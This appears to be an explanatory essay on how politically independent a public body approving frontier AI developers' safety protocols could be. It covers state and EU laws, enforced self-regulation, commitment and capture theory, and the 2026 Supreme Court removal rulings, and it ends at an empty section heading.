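# Political independence of bodies that would approve AI safety protocols

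## What approving a safety protocol would involve, and who could do it

A safety protocol is a document in which a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Many companies and laws call it a safety framework. Developers write these documents themselves. The largest developers began doing so voluntarily, and since 2025 three US states have made it compulsory. The European Union accepts it as one way to meet a legal duty.

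Some proposals go further and would have a public body approve the protocol. This approver would have legal power to accept, reject or require changes to a protocol, or to allow or block the release of a model under it. Its decisions could be worth billions to the companies seeking approval, and a president or minister might care just as much about the result. Whether it could decide free of pressure from either depends on which decisions it makes and on who can dismiss its leaders, give them orders or cut off its funding.

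### What the laws now require

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists in detail what a protocol must cover. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

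The protocol has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters. The central ones concern capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer defines these thresholds, explains how it tests for them and what safeguards follow from the results, and reviews the results and safeguards before it releases the model or uses it widely in-house. It also explains how it uses third parties to check the work. The other matters are outside standards, updates to the protocol, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

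SB 53 requires the developer to publish this document, follow it and review it every year. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. But the act doesn't give any official the power to review the protocol and reject it. A developer that finds one of its thresholds too restrictive can raise it if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under an approval regime, the developer would need consent first. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

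*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

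New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same protocols and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike SB 53, it also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An Illinois act signed in July 2026 adds yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits provide outside review, but the auditors don't have a regulator's power to refuse approval.

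In Europe, the duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to the few providers whose models carry what the act calls systemic risk. They can meet it by signing the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories commit to create, implement and update a protocol and to notify the EU's AI Office of it. Notification is weaker than approval, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among the measures the Commission can take from 2 August 2026. A regulator that can recall a model has a power close to approval, though it can use that power only after release.

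California may move in the same direction. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the recommendations released in November, the state would set baseline standards, require outside verification and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). For now, verification is voluntary under a separate California law and is done by independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state licenses to check developers.

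### Enforced self-regulation

The idea of a regulator approving rules that a firm has written for itself is much older than AI policy. The criminologist John Braithwaite named the idea and proposed a design for it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He wanted an alternative both to detailed government rules, which he thought slow, costly and bad for innovation, and to trusting companies to police themselves, which he thought naive. He had seen that companies often inspect better than governments do. At one drug plant in Australia, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one person for one day a year, with advance notice. But a company that is able to regulate itself well may not be willing to do so.

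His model runs in four steps.

1. The firm drafts. Government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances.
2. The regulator approves the draft or sends it back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment at this stage, and no draft may fall below minimum standards that the legislature has set.
3. The firm's own staff monitor. The company pays for an internal compliance group, and government inspectors mostly audit that group's independence and toughness. If management overrules the group, the compliance director must tell the regulator, and commits a crime by staying silent.
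4. The regulator punishes breaches. Once the regulator has approved the company's rules, breaking them is an offence.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) revised the model of enforced self-regulation and explained that it is "enforced" in two senses, because the state requires the firm to regulate itself and can also enforce the firm's own rules. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that close cooperation between a regulator and an industry leads to capture, a regulator's lasting tendency to put the industry's interest above the public's, so they gave unions and public interest groups a seat on the inspection group where feasible.

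No industry had the whole model in 1982, but several had parts of it. American coal mining came closest on approval. Mine operators submitted their own plans for holding up the roof, and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration approved them against written criteria for different support techniques. The approved plans were binding. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sent an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to prison for 60 days for departing from the plan, the only such imprisonment Braithwaite knew of. The agency could handle the work of approval. Most plans took a couple of person-days, though an innovative one could take up to thirty. Safety protocols for frontier models would surely fall at the slow end of that range, but only a handful of companies would be submitting them.

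SB 53 includes the first and last steps of this model, and part of the third through its rules on internal governance and whistleblowers, but it skips the second. Braithwaite also found a precedent for skipping that step. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could fine companies for departing from their own oil-spill plans, even though it read a plan only after a spill. Before then, a professional engineer certified that the plan followed good practice. IVOs might do a similar job for AI.

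Braithwaite acknowledged weaknesses in the model, including two that bear directly on independence. First, a national campaign group will fight a lax national standard but is less likely to contest one factory's permit, so case-by-case approval may leave the regulator to face the company alone. He proposed setting the most important limits nationally, in public, and making them non-negotiable. Second, he expected company lawyers to study their own rules far more carefully than any official would, and to get loopholes approved. He admitted he had no satisfactory answer to this, though he suspected that complicated general rules are just as easy to evade.

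### Four decisions open to pressure

"Approval" covers several decisions, which need not belong to the same body, and pressure can reach each of them separately.

Somebody has to set the standard that a protocol must meet, and that process is open to political pressure. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 emerged weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators removed a clause that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), though this doesn't prove that lobbying caused the removal. New York's act also lost its audit requirement, and its fines were reduced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

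The next step is approving the individual protocol. Mine safety officials told Braithwaite of cases in which protests by local miners had forced the agency to reverse its approval of roof plans. This pressure came from outside the agency, but it came from the people who would be working under those roofs, and a body closed to all outside influence would have missed their objections.

An approver that has already accepted a protocol might also have to decide whether a particular model can be released under it. The nearest equivalent in Braithwaite's material is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. A federal panel that reported in 1977 had investigated allegations that the agency victimised staff who took an adversarial line. In a footnote, Braithwaite cited many of the panel's findings to support his impression that officials hostile to business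 stay in junior posts while those with a "cooperative relationship" with industry rise. This is only an impression, but if it is right, nobody has to order reviewers to release a drug, because they can work out which decisions help their careers.

Last, someone has to act when a developer breaks its protocol. Even a strict protocol does little in a year when nobody enforces it. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the EPA's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act fell to 27 percent of their 1977 peak in the first years of the Reagan administration. After a backlash, enforcement rose to 30 percent above the 1977 level by 1984.

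### Commissions and executive agencies

The two main kinds of body that could take these decisions are independent commissions and executive agencies. An independent commission has several members who serve fixed terms. Its statute gives them for-cause protection, which means they can be dismissed only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has this form, although the Supreme Court removed the main legal support for such protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. An executive agency, such as the EPA or the FDA, has a head whom a president, minister or department head can instruct or dismiss at will.

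Dismissal gets most of the attention, but a government can control a regulator through five channels.

| Channel | Independent commission | Executive agency |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The president or a minister appoints members for fixed terms, often with the legislature's consent, and can dismiss them only for cause | A superior or the president chooses the head and can dismiss that person at any time |
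| Instruction | Members decide by vote, and the statute gives nobody the right to direct them | A superior can tell the head what to decide, within the law |
| Money | The legislature votes a budget, or regulated firms pay fees | Often part of a department's budget, which the department can cut or redirect |
| Remit | The statute lists the body's tasks | The statute does so if there is one; otherwise the department decides |
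| Existence | Only the legislature can abolish it | The same, if the legislature created it; otherwise the department can close it |

The two forms differ by definition only in the rows on dismissal and instruction. The other rows depend on how a legislature drafts the law. An executive agency with its own statute and steady fee income could be harder to defund or abolish than a commission that must ask the legislature for money every year.

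Under the state AI laws, the California office that receives incident reports and the New York office that will make rules are both in the executive branch, under the governor. But both states give enforcement powers to an Attorney General whom voters elect separately and whom the governor cannot simply dismiss.

### Formal and actual independence

All of the protections in the table concern formal independence, the protection from control that a statute gives a body. This can differ from actual independence, which is how far the body's decisions are free of outside control. Enforcement at the EPA had collapsed by 1982 and more than recovered by 1984. The politics around the agency had changed, but its formal position had not, and the president could dismiss its head at will in both years.

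Independence from politicians is also different from independence from industry. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association said it had commented on 60 proposed regulations over three or four years. He said at least a third never appeared in final form, and every one incorporated a significant part of the association's suggestions. A British industry official told Braithwaite that many government regulations were written in the trade association's offices. For-cause protection would not stop this kind of influence, because an industry with such access does not need to get a regulator fired.

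Industry can also influence an approver through politicians. When he signed the Illinois act, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president had failed to pass something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). If he is right, insulating an approver from politicians would block one way for industry to influence it, but industry could still try to influence it directly.

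Two public bodies have the longest record of testing frontier models. One is a US Commerce Department unit that began as the AI Safety Institute and has gone by the initials CAISSI since autumn 2026. The other is the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department. Neither government set up its institute to approve safety protocols. Their history is therefore indirect evidence about how independent an approver would be, because they could test models and give advice, and a government may put much more pressure on a body that can refuse approval.

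## Theory: the cases for insulating approval and for political control

A politician who approves a frontier model gets credit quickly, through new products, investment and the goodwill of a powerful company. If the model contributes to a disaster years later, that politician may well have left office. The case for an independent approver starts from this gap in timing. Those who favor political control point out that voters can remove a president or a government but not a commission.

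### The commitment argument

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone made the argument for regulators in general in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998). The argument has four steps.

1. Elected politicians hold power for a limited time, so they have little reason to pursue policies that pay off only after the next election.
2. A legislature cannot bind the next one. Any promise it makes about future policy is open to reversal, and people know this.
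3. Modern regulation works largely by changing what people and companies expect. A rule that nobody believes will last has little effect even while it is in force.
4. Governments can therefore gain by handing some decisions to a body that doesn't face elections and that they cannot easily overrule.

Expertise alone doesn't explain why governments do this, Majone notes, because ministries can hire experts too.

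To see how the first step leads to bad approvals, suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would bring a benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of a later harm of 400. The expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20, twice the benefit, so a careful approver would refuse. An official who counts only 40% of the later harm, because most of it would fall on a successor, sees an expected loss of 8, which is less than the benefit, and approves. Anyone who counts less than half of the later harm would do the same.

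In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) modeled policymakers who agree on society's goals and give proper weight to all the later effects of their actions. These policymakers still get worse results by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, because companies and households act first, based on what they expect the government to do later.

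Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. Once houses are built there, dams and levees are worth their cost. People know this, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. If the government could convince everyone that it would never protect the houses, nobody would build them. Kydland and Prescott show that deciding case by case matches the best plan only if people's earlier choices don't respond to expected policy, or if those choices don't affect welfare.

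A trained model is in much the same position as the houses. Suppose a model has a benefit of 10 and a 2% chance of causing the same harm of 400, an expected loss of 8. The developer could have removed the risk by spending 3 on safeguards during training, but it's now too late to add them. An official who counts all of the harm approves the model, because 10 is more than 8, and society gains 2. If the developer had expected a refusal, it would have paid for the safeguards, and society would have gained 7. Announcing a strict policy doesn't help, because the developer can predict that the official will prefer to approve the model once it exists.

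Longer terms of office might correct the short-sightedness in the 5% case, but they would not help in the 2% case, which needs either a binding rule or an approver who is stricter than the public would be when the decision is made. An official who counted harm at more than 125% of its value would refuse, and the developer would know it. Monetary economists reached a similar answer for inflation. According to Bo's *Supermajority voting rules*, Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the public does, can balance commitment against flexibility.

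### When delegation makes a promise believable

Majone's historical example is the American gas, water and power companies that city governments regulated in the nineteenth century. Once a company had laid its pipes, a city council could win votes by forcing prices below cost, and companies that foresaw this had reason not to invest. Nearly thirty states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to solve this problem. But those commissions protected an industry from politicians who would have been too harsh, whereas an AI approver would have to resist politicians who were too lenient. Majone also argues that a national pollution regulator that sets its own level of enforcement will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms. This is closer to the AI case, because a government whose country is home to a leading AI developer has the same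 temptation.

Gilardi (2007) argues in *Same, But Different* that delegation works only if the delegate is not prone to the same changes of mind as the politicians and the politicians are unable to influence its decisions. This goes against the usual advice to delegate to somebody who shares your goals. If a president fills an independent commission with allies who count only 40% of later harm, as the president does, the commission will approve the same models the president would have.

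In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum raised a deeper objection. He argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government that can't keep a promise to be strict may not keep a promise to leave the approver alone either. *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino 2008) examines this in a model where committing to delegation is exactly as hard as committing to a policy. In this model, McCallum is right if the best policy is fixed in advance, but delegation does improve credibility if the government also needs room to adjust. AI approval surely belongs in the second group, since tests written into a statute could be out of date within a year or two. If a limit is stable, the legislature can write the rule itself, as Braithwaite wanted it to do for the most important rules.

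Bo argues that a committee with a well-chosen supermajority rule can serve as a commitment device and still respond to surprises. For example, a five-member approval body might require four votes to release a model that had crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds, and three votes for everything else.

Governments also insulate agencies for a more self-interested reason. A coalition that expects to lose power may want to stop its successors from changing its policies (Gilardi, *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, 2005). In the United States, Congress created independent agencies more often between 1947 and 1990 when the other party held the presidency, according to research cited in Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010). Insulation preserves whatever the founders put in place, so it will protect weak approvals if they write a weak standard or choose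 lenient first members.

### What staggered terms do

Fixed terms slow down a change of direction. On a commission with five seats, five-year terms and one term ending each year, a new president appoints one member a year and reaches a majority of three only in the third year, if nobody leaves early. A president who can dismiss members at will can get a majority immediately, perhaps without appointing anyone. If the president dismisses three opponents, the two remaining members control the commission, provided that two are enough for a quorum.

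In practice presidents have usually gained a majority before the third year. Barkow reports that since the 1920s a president who took over from the other party has usually had a party majority on independent commissions within 13 or 14 months, although Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20. This is partly because many appointees leave early, and partly because most commissions limit each party to a bare majority, so a new president often inherits two friendly members and needs only one more. On many commissions the president can also immediately replace the chair with a friendlier member, and the chair often controls staff, budget preparation and the agenda.

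Staggered terms therefore protect an approver for roughly one to three years. That is enough time to finish reviewing a model that a new president wants released quickly, but not enough to outlast a president who keeps filling seats.

### The case for political control

Whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for large benefits is partly a question of values, and experts have no special right to answer it for everyone else. On this view, the decision belongs to someone voters can remove. Barkow, who favours insulation for some agencies, concedes that "one person's political pressure is another person's democratic accountability".

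American legal scholars have developed this view furthest. Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein argued in 1994 that the framers of the US Constitution gave executive power to one person to promote coordination, accountability and efficiency. Alexander Hamilton had written that people feel responsibility most strongly when they don't share it. If a commission approves a disastrous model by three votes to two, the president can blame the commission and each member can blame the others. Majone lists such blame avoidance among legislators' reasons for delegating. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2001 that presidents answer to a national electorate and so tend to favor the general interest over local ones. Justice Antonin Scalia added in 2009 that independent agencies remained political, because they had exchanged presidential oversight for greater subservience to Congress.

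An executive agency can also act faster than a commission. If people start using a released model to mount cyberattacks, the agency's head can order a halt within the hour, while a commission has to assemble its members, hear the evidence and vote. A legislature could reduce the delay by letting the commission's chair suspend a release alone for a few days until the full commission decides.

Secret intelligence is harder to deal with. The danger of a release may depend on whether a foreign spy service has stolen the model's weights, or whether a terrorist group is looking for the help the model gives. Intelligence agencies report to the president or to ministers, so commission members might see only what the executive chose to show them, even if they held security clearances. Yet secrecy can also hide a political motive, because outsiders cannot check a decision based on evidence they aren't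 allowed to see. One compromise would let the president block a release on security grounds but never force one through. This would not weaken the approver's standards, but it would give presidents a way to punish companies that had displeased them.

An insulated approver may also become too cautious. Suppose a model offers a benefit of 10 and a 1% chance of a harm of 400, which is an expected loss of 4. A commission member who gives harm triple weight counts the loss as 12 and refuses approval, so society forgoes a net gain of 6. A member could plausibly weigh harm this way, because the public will blame an approver for a disaster but will rarely notice a useful product that never appeared. Majone calls the losses that arise when delegates don't share the aims of the people who gave them power "agency costs". Here voters bear those losses and can't dismiss anyone over them.

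Critics make the broader charge that politically independent bodies promote rule by experts and so strengthen populists. Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, answers that these bodies differ too much to be judged as a group.

Supporters of insulation have replies to the accountability objection. Majone argues that governments should make regulators more accountable without reducing their independence. A body that approves AI safety protocols could, for example, publish reasons for every decision, be subject to court review and answer regular questions from the legislature. The economist Dani Rodrik, in *How Democratic Is the Euro* (2018), accepts that voters may sensibly limit their own future choices, but only where this improves the long-term performance of their democracy. Barkow also cites scholars who doubt Kagan's account of the presidency. They argue that presidents often have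 reasons to favour particular regions or groups, and that people don't choose a president on the details of policy. Few people would vote a president out over the approval of one safety protocol unless something went badly wrong.

These replies work best if the legislature decides how much risk is acceptable and the approver only judges whether a protocol meets that standard. They are much weaker if the statute requires the approver to prevent "unreasonable" risk without defining it, because the approver's unelected members would then be making that value judgement themselves.

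### Capture, and whose hand insulation strengthens

In the commitment argument, politicians are the main danger. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries obtain regulation from politicians, usually for their own benefit. A favourable rule may be worth a lot of money to each company and cost each voter very little, so voters don't learn about it, while the industry supplies political parties with votes and money. Stigler's main example was the quota on imported oil, which by his account cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year.

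Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Limits were stricter in states where the average rail journey was short and trucks therefore competed more directly with trains. They were looser where many farms owned trucks and where the roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This supports the claim that economic interests shape rules, but the role of road quality suggests that the public interest mattered too. An anniversary essay in ProMarket criticises Stigler for overclaiming on this point.

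Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Later economists have applied the idea to safety rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, whose costs large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators can. An AI developer might similarly lobby for lenient review of its own protocol and for an approval process too expensive for new rivals. Laws that apply only to the largest developers, as SB 53's main duties do, reduce the risk of shutting out new rivals.

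Several scholars have argued that insulation from politicians makes an approver less able to resist such pressure. The political scientist Marver Bernstein wrote in 1955 that independent commissions had proved more open to private pressure than other government bodies, and Lessig and Sunstein thought an independent agency "highly likely to fall victim to factional capture". A commission without a president behind it may have nobody powerful to defend it against a rich industry. Several of the bodies that Stigler described as serving the industries they regulated were independent commissions, including the aviation board and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railways. But he didn't compare them with executive agencies, so his examples don't show that the commissions were worse.

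Barkow takes the other side, drawing on Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who argue that an industry able to capture an agency can capture the White House too, because presidents need money and votes to win elections. They also point out that White House review of draft rules is less open than an agency's own process, so outsiders are less likely to notice industry influence there. Barkow cites a government audit of twelve rules, which found that White House review had led to significant changes in eight.

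Theory doesn't settle the choice between insulation and political control, because the answer probably depends on how the industry seeks influence. For-cause protection hinders developers who work through the president. But it may even make matters worse when developers influence the approver directly, through job offers, technical advice or the threat of lawsuits, because it removes a check by a politician who would have objected.

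### Money, staff and information

In *Designing Agency Independence*, a review of Barkow's article, Metzger (2011) observes that the right structure depends on what an agency is meant to be independent from. Barkow is concerned with agencies that face a powerful industry and a scattered public. She argues that dismissal rules are useful but far from sufficient for these agencies. Presidents rarely need to dismiss anyone, because they choose people who already agree with them, and officials usually resign when asked.

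She thinks funding is one of the things lawyers have overlooked. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has for-cause protection, but by 2010 it had gone about thirty years without a significant budget increase after inflation, as had the EPA, an executive agency. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001, said Congress constantly threatened to cut the SEC's budget if it regulated aggressively.

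Fees from regulated companies can free an agency from this pressure, but they create a new one if the companies can choose their regulator. Two federal banking agencies competed for fee-paying banks by overriding state consumer protection laws on the banks' behalf. IVOs would have a similar incentive to be lenient if each AI developer could choose and pay its own IVO.

Staffing rules matter because officials may be thinking about their next job. Barkow suggests requiring relevant expertise and temporarily barring senior officials from jobs that involve dealing with their old agency. She admits that strict limits could deter good candidates. That would be a serious problem in AI, where developers employ much of the talent. Stigler had similarly concluded that preaching to commissioners was useless, and that a commission would change only if its political support changed and its members' rewards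 no longer depended on serving the industry.

A regulator needs the power to demand evidence from the industry, which often holds the only copy. It also needs the freedom to publish, because voters cannot support an agency in a dispute they don't know about. Barkow would let agencies testify to Congress without White House clearance. An approver that could publish its test results might be safer from quiet pressure than one whose members had secure tenure but no right to speak publicly.

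She also wants other enforcers to share the work, especially state attorneys general, who acted against Wall Street abuses before the SEC did. Bagley replied in *Agency Hygiene* (2010) that her approach leaves open what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured, which Congress may take a very long time to reform. The risk of such a delay is a reason to get the design of an AI approver right at the start.

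### Predictions

These theories lead to different expectations about how real regulators behave.

- If for-cause protection matters, commissions should change course more slowly than executive agencies after an election, and presidents should gain influence over them when courts remove the protection.
- If short-sightedness is the main problem, approvers under direct political control should be lenient while harm seems remote and become much stricter after a visible accident.
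- If Barkow is right, most pressure should come through budgets, appointments, remits and limits on publication, with few open dismissals. Commissions with weak funding should do no better than executive agencies.
- If McCallum is right, governments should weaken or bypass an independent approver as soon as it blocks something they badly want.
- If Stigler is right, large developers should support approval rules that burden their rivals, and regulators of both kinds should favour the industry when their staff depend on it for jobs or information.
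- If the defenders of political control are right, insulated approvers should respond more slowly in emergencies and refuse or delay more products whose benefits exceed their risks.

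## Court rulings: what US law now allows

In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law allowed a president to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, and told Slaughter that keeping her on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction on dismissals violates the Constitution.

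Congress can still set up an AI commission with several members, fixed terms and seats for both parties. But if the commission's approvals bind companies, Congress almost certainly can't stop a president from dismissing its members at will.

### From Myers to Collins

The Constitution lets Congress remove officials by impeachment but doesn't otherwise say who can dismiss them. Courts have inferred an answer from Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to the president.

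In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent for a president to fire a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson had fired one without the consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft went further than the case needed and wrote that presidents must be able to dismiss the officials who carry out the laws for them.

The Court changed direction nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. The justices ruled unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause, because they considered the commissioners' work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

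*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld protection from removal for an independent counsel who investigated alleged crimes by senior officials. The Court no longer relied on the "quasi" labels and instead asked whether the protection interfered with the president's ability to do his job. But it acknowledged in a footnote that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive to some degree, whereas *Humphrey's Executor* had assumed they were not executive.

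*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) struck down double protection, in which officials who could be dismissed only for cause answered to superiors who could also be dismissed only for cause. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court held that Congress could not protect an agency's sole director from dismissal at will by the president. The lead opinion suggested that Congress could fix this by giving the bureau several members, as the FTC had. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the sole director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and the Court refused to make an exception for an agency with narrower powers. The sole director of a body that approves AI safety protocols would therefore be unlikely to keep such protection just because the body's powers were narrow.

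### The majority's reasoning in Slaughter

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote for the Supreme Court in *Slaughter*, began with Article II, which gives the executive power to one person. Most states then had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the framers deliberately rejected that model. No president can carry out the laws alone, so other officials use his power for him. If he couldn't dismiss them, Roberts argued, they could use that power against his wishes, and he could no longer be accountable for it. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments on the understanding that the president could already dismiss their heads.

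Roberts then overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. He wrote that later rulings had already classed most of what the FTC does as executive, and that nobody could say which agencies the 1935 decision still covered. He replaced it with a short test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The FTC met this test because it makes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and sues companies in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

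Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years. Roberts replied that Congress had no right to rely on power that belonged to the president. He doubted, as Scalia had, that protected agencies are free from politics, and he cited Kagan's 2001 article in support, though Kagan joined the dissent. He also worried that if Slaughter's argument let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal whenever it thought this reasonable, Congress could do the same for the people who run the Department of Commerce, which houses the US institute.

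### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, rejected this reading of 1789. In her account, the first Congress debated whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, but did not decide whether a statute could limit the reasons for one. She wrote that nearly every scholar who has studied the debate agrees with her on this, including some who broadly support the majority's view of the presidency. Roberts thought the distinction made no difference. If dismissal is part of the executive power, he wrote, Congress can't limit it any more than it can limit the president's power to pardon.

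Sotomayor also relied on historical practice. Congress gave members of the Interstate Commerce Commission for-cause protection in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents have since accepted similar laws. Roberts answered that long use doesn't make an arrangement constitutional. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, even though Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into statutes over 50 years.

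Her most useful argument for anyone designing an AI approver is that the rest of a commission's structure depends on its dismissal rules. A president can get around a rule reserving seats for the other party by firing everyone who holds one, as Trump did at the FTC when he dismissed both remaining Democrats. He can also end a fixed term at any time, and he could reduce a five-member commission to its chair by dismissing the other four members.

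Sotomayor also pointed out that presidents had plenty of influence over the FTC while its commissioners had for-cause protection. Presidents chose its chair, the White House budget office could use its funding to put pressure on its policies, and its priorities changed markedly from one administration to the next. She used this to show that the president didn't need the power to dismiss commissioners at will. But it also suggests that the protection was weaker than its defenders claimed. Barkow observed that presidents had rarely needed to dismiss anyone. That changed in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump has dismissed dozens of officials who had for-cause protection, and members of at least eight agencies went to court. One of the officials he dismissed was a nuclear safety commissioner.

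### What happens to a commission's powers

Roberts noted that the Supreme Court has usually cut an invalid removal protection out of a statute and left the rest in force. Suppose Congress gave a new AI commission wide powers because it believed the members would be independent. If a court later struck out their removal protection, the commission would keep those powers and the president would control it.

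Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but was troubled by this result. He warned that presidents now control powers that Congress might never have granted had it known who would end up with them. Congress would struggle to take them back, because a president could veto the attempt and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants the courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking Congress can hand over. No other justice signed his opinion, but an AI statute that left "unreasonable" risk undefined would be an obvious target for a challenge on those grounds.

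### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history. By five votes to four, the justices let Cook keep her post while her case continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them.

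Roberts also wrote this opinion, and he based the protection on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Private shareholders chose all of the First Bank's directors and 20 of the Second Bank's 25, so presidents controlled neither. Alexander Hamilton, who had proposed the First Bank, wanted its directors to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Roberts concluded that the founders had deliberately kept monetary policy away from politicians and that the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement.

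Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, called the comparison a poor one because the early banks did not regulate anybody, whereas the Federal Reserve's board regulates much of the economy. Sotomayor, who voted with Roberts in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only monetary policy should qualify. Her question is fair, because Hamilton's worry about short-term temptation is the commitment argument, and it applies just as well to a president who wants a powerful model released before an election.

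An AI body would still have great difficulty claiming the same exemption. Roberts based it on two banks from the founding period, not on a general rule that Congress may protect any agency whose work suffers from short-term thinking. No early federal body licensed a dangerous new technology outside the president's control. Extending the exemption would also take two votes beyond the three *Slaughter* dissenters. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only members of the *Slaughter* majority who joined them in *Cook*, and both tied the exemption to the history of central banking.

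*Cook* shows how for-cause protection limits dismissals where it survives. Roberts required a substantial reason for dismissal, and said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the official's duties, and whether the president simply wants somebody more congenial. The official must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A court can keep the official in office while the case goes on, which could matter a great deal to an approver because a model might be on the market long before a lawsuit ends.

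### Three possible AI bodies

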